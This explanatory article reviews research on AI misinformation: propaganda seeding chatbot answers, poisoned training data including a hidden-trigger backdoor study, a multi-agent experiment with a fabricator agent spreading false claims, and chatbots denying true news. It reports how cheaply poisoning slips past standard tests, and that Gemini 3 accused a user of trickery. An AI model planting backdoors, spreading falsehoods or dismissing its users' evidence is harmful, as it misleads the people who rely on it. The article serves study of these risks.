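Organised campaigns can publish far more than one reporter can. The best-known example is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aiming to influence AI models more than human readers. Their audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

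Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result a few weeks later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. The figures for NewsGuard's audit come from the AI Incident Database.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
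| Material | 15 false claims, each in three styles of prompt | 13 prompts |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a falsehood | 33.6% | 5% |
| Gave no real answer | 18.2% | not counted separately |

Wording probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard presented each claim in an innocent prompt, a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malign prompt like one a propagandist might write. A chatbot that obeys a malign prompt may be following instructions without believing the claim. Sadeghi told DW that malign prompts were the most likely to produce falsehoods, but that the other two kinds also produced them. An average of 33% could, for instance, combine rates of 10% for innocent prompts, 30% for leading ones and 60% for malign ones.

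Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers, that it chose obscure claims, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation. Obscurity can't explain much of the difference between their results and NewsGuard's, because ten of their own 13 prompts came from NewsGuard or matched very specific Pravda stories. The other three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. One of the NewsGuard prompts, listed in the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, is about whether Zelensky banned Truth Social.

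The 5% is also less precise than a figure from 416 independent answers would be, because the answers came from only 13 prompts, with 32 answers each. If one more of those prompts had fooled every chatbot every time, the figure would have risen by nearly eight percentage points. The four chatbots were also among the most widely used, so they may have been better than the average of the ten NewsGuard tested.

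The academics conclude that data voids, not deliberate "grooming" of models, explain why chatbots cite Pravda. All 34 answers that cited the network came from the ten narrow prompts rather than the three about widely debunked claims. This is good evidence that Pravda pages surface where other coverage is thin. But the two explanations are compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles can find or create such voids. Lawfare describes a related tactic, in which propagandists pass a story through many layers of sites until it appears in search results.

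Citing Pravda and believing it were also largely separate problems. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood used a Pravda link to do so. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, but about 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini. Most of the false answers therefore came from something else, such as other websites, the model's training or a guess that agreed with the question. Repeating the prompts with web search switched off would help distinguish these.

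NewsGuard also regularly audits how chatbots respond to false claims in the news, whatever their source. The share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to developers making their chatbots less likely to decline questions and giving them access to the web. Chatbots that decline fewer questions have more chances to repeat a falsehood, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the models had become more gullible. The figure was just over 28% by January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

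NewsGuard (2025) reported a "fail rate" of 40% for June 2025, but only 28.5% of answers contained the falsehood. The fail rate also counted the 11.5% of answers in which a chatbot declined to respond.

The most recent test is more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR wrote with NewsGuard about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but the summaries at the top of search results gave more cause for caution, depending on the product.

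### Poisoned training data

A falsehood that gets into a model's weights is harder to remove than a web page. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, after replacing one million of those tokens (0.001%) with machine-written misinformation about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's output rose by a modest 4.8%, but the 2,000 false articles cost about five dollars to write. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

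A second experiment is easy to confuse with this one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to behave normally except when a hidden trigger phrase made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training tokens.

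A model with a hidden trigger has learned to respond to a phrase in a particular way, not to believe a false claim. The phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so no other text teaches the model a different response. This may be why the amount of clean text made so little difference. Accurate text contradicts false claims about vaccines, as it does the false rules in Krestnikov's small models, and a larger collection will contain more accurate text. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to make a model believe false claims about vaccines.

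It might be a better guide for an invented disease or product, because there are no accurate documents to counter the false ones. Researchers could test this by planting false claims about real and invented subjects in the same pretraining run, and varying the amount of clean text while keeping the number of false documents fixed.

### False beliefs among agents

AI agents are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, often by searching the web and exchanging messages with one another. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a falsehood spreads in a small group of agents. The paper compares this spread to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

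Each group had six agents, including a fabricator instructed to promote a false claim. The other five had no instruction to favour it. In each round, the agents searched a simulated web, read their neighbours' messages, stated whether they accepted the claim, rejected it or were uncertain, and updated their private notes. The fabricator and any agent that had accepted the claim also each published an article supporting it every round, which other agents could then find.

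Each of the 540 claims was about something that does not exist, such as a seventh member of the K-pop group IVE. The table gives the average for four Qwen3 models when they saw only the claim and after ten rounds.

| Plausibility of the claim | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| High: an ordinary addition, such as a new band member | 2.4% | 97.8% |
| Moderate: unusual but feasible | 1.3% | 96.0% |
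| Low: very unexpected, but coherent | 0.4% | 83.9% |
| None: breaks a law of logic, mathematics or physics | 0.0% | 82.4% |

(The first column is low partly by design, since the researchers had discarded any claim that a smaller Qwen model accepted by itself.)

Plausibility made a difference, but a smaller one than in Slocum and colleagues' finetuning experiments. It is understandable for a model to accept that a band has a new member after reading several articles about her. Accepting the claims in the last row, one of which concerned a largest prime number, is much harder to excuse because the models needed no outside evidence to identify them as false.

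Newer commercial models accepted fewer of the claims. Averaged over three patterns of communication, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 35%, Claude Opus 5 40%, GPT-5.5 50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88%. Size alone did not help. In the Qwen family, the model with 8 billion parameters accepted 85% of the claims, and the one with 32 billion accepted 94.5%.

In these runs, the fabricator used the same model as its targets. With the small Qwen3-8B as the fabricator, the acceptance rate in a sample of 100 claims fell to 10% for Claude Opus 5 and 31% for GPT-5.5. A more capable model may therefore be both harder to fool and better at fooling others.

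Most of the spread came from search. Yu and colleagues switched the channels on and off for Qwen3-8B:

| What the agents could use | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Private notes only | 6.6% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Preventing the deceived agents from publishing made almost no difference either (83.1%). This is mainly another case in which planted false pages were the only source on a subject, since the researchers had checked that no background page mentioned the invented subjects. In a separate test, a single false article among ten search results led Qwen3-8B to accept 88% of the claims.

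The researchers withdrew the fabricator at round 5 to see whether the beliefs would persist without it. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, in both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. But the false articles stayed online, and search alone was enough to produce nearly all of the effect. The researchers would have to delete the articles as well to find out whether the agents' own notes and conversations can sustain a belief.

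Warnings in advance did little. Without any defence, Qwen3-8B accepted 84.4% of the claims. A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence reduced this to 79.7%. Labelling the genuine background pages as official reduced it only to 83.4%, which is unsurprising because those pages never mentioned the claim. Articles refuting the claim, added after the fabricator had left, reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent reduced it to 27.8%.

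The two effective measures required somebody to know that the claim was false. It is also unclear how much the corrections' effect on the agents depended on their being true, because the experiment did not include a false "correction". One might work just as well on these agents, since false search results swayed Slocum and colleagues' Llama models about as much as true ones.

False beliefs also affected the agents' recommendations. When asked to recommend three items in the relevant category, they included the invented one in 13% to 76% of answers, depending on the model and on whether they searched again. Yu and colleagues describe a similar real-world case in China in 2026. Paid services posted many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that does not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

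### Rejecting true news

Every claim in NewsGuard's audits and in the experiment with agents was false. A system that denied anything surprising would get a perfect score on both but would be useless for following the news. Some deployed systems have denied surprising news that was true.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade Google's new Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, that the year was 2025. The model accused him of trying to trick it, dismissed the news articles and images he showed it as AI-generated fakes, and pointed to supposed signs of forgery in them (TechCrunch, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025, and hilarity ensued*, 2025). Karpathy then realised that the model's search tool was off. Once it could search, Gemini accepted the date and apologised.

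The articles and the search results supported the same conclusion, but Gemini trusted only the search results, which it had fetched itself. This was partly reasonable, because a user can forge an article more easily than a whole set of search results. But Gemini also treated unfamiliar events in the articles as evidence of forgery, which was a poor reason because any genuine article from after its training cutoff would also describe unfamiliar events.

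On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, WIRED asked several chatbots why this had happened, and reported the answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026). Gemini confirmed the news. Claude at first had no information about it, then searched the web and gave an up-to-date account. ChatGPT flatly denied that there had been an invasion or a capture, as did Perplexity, which is built around web search.

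Perplexity had made a similar error the previous September, after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk. CBS News found that the company's bot on the social network X had called the shooting a hypothetical scenario and suggested that a White House statement about Kirk's death was fabricated.

Search therefore fixed the problem for Gemini and Claude, but having a search tool did not guarantee a right answer. In many products, the model decides whether to search. If its prior assigns a very low probability to an event that did happen, it may answer without searching and leave the error uncorrected. Developers could avoid this by making the system search whenever a user mentions a recent event, however unlikely it sounds.

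That rule would have helped with Maduro, but it would also have led the chatbots to Germain's hot dog ranking. In the first hours after a real event, the web may hold only a few reports of it, as with a hoax. The two differ in where the reports come from and whether they are independent, which models have been worst at weighing. An audit could measure both kinds of error by pairing each false story with a true one that the model would have rated equally unlikely beforehand, and asking about both on the day they appeared.
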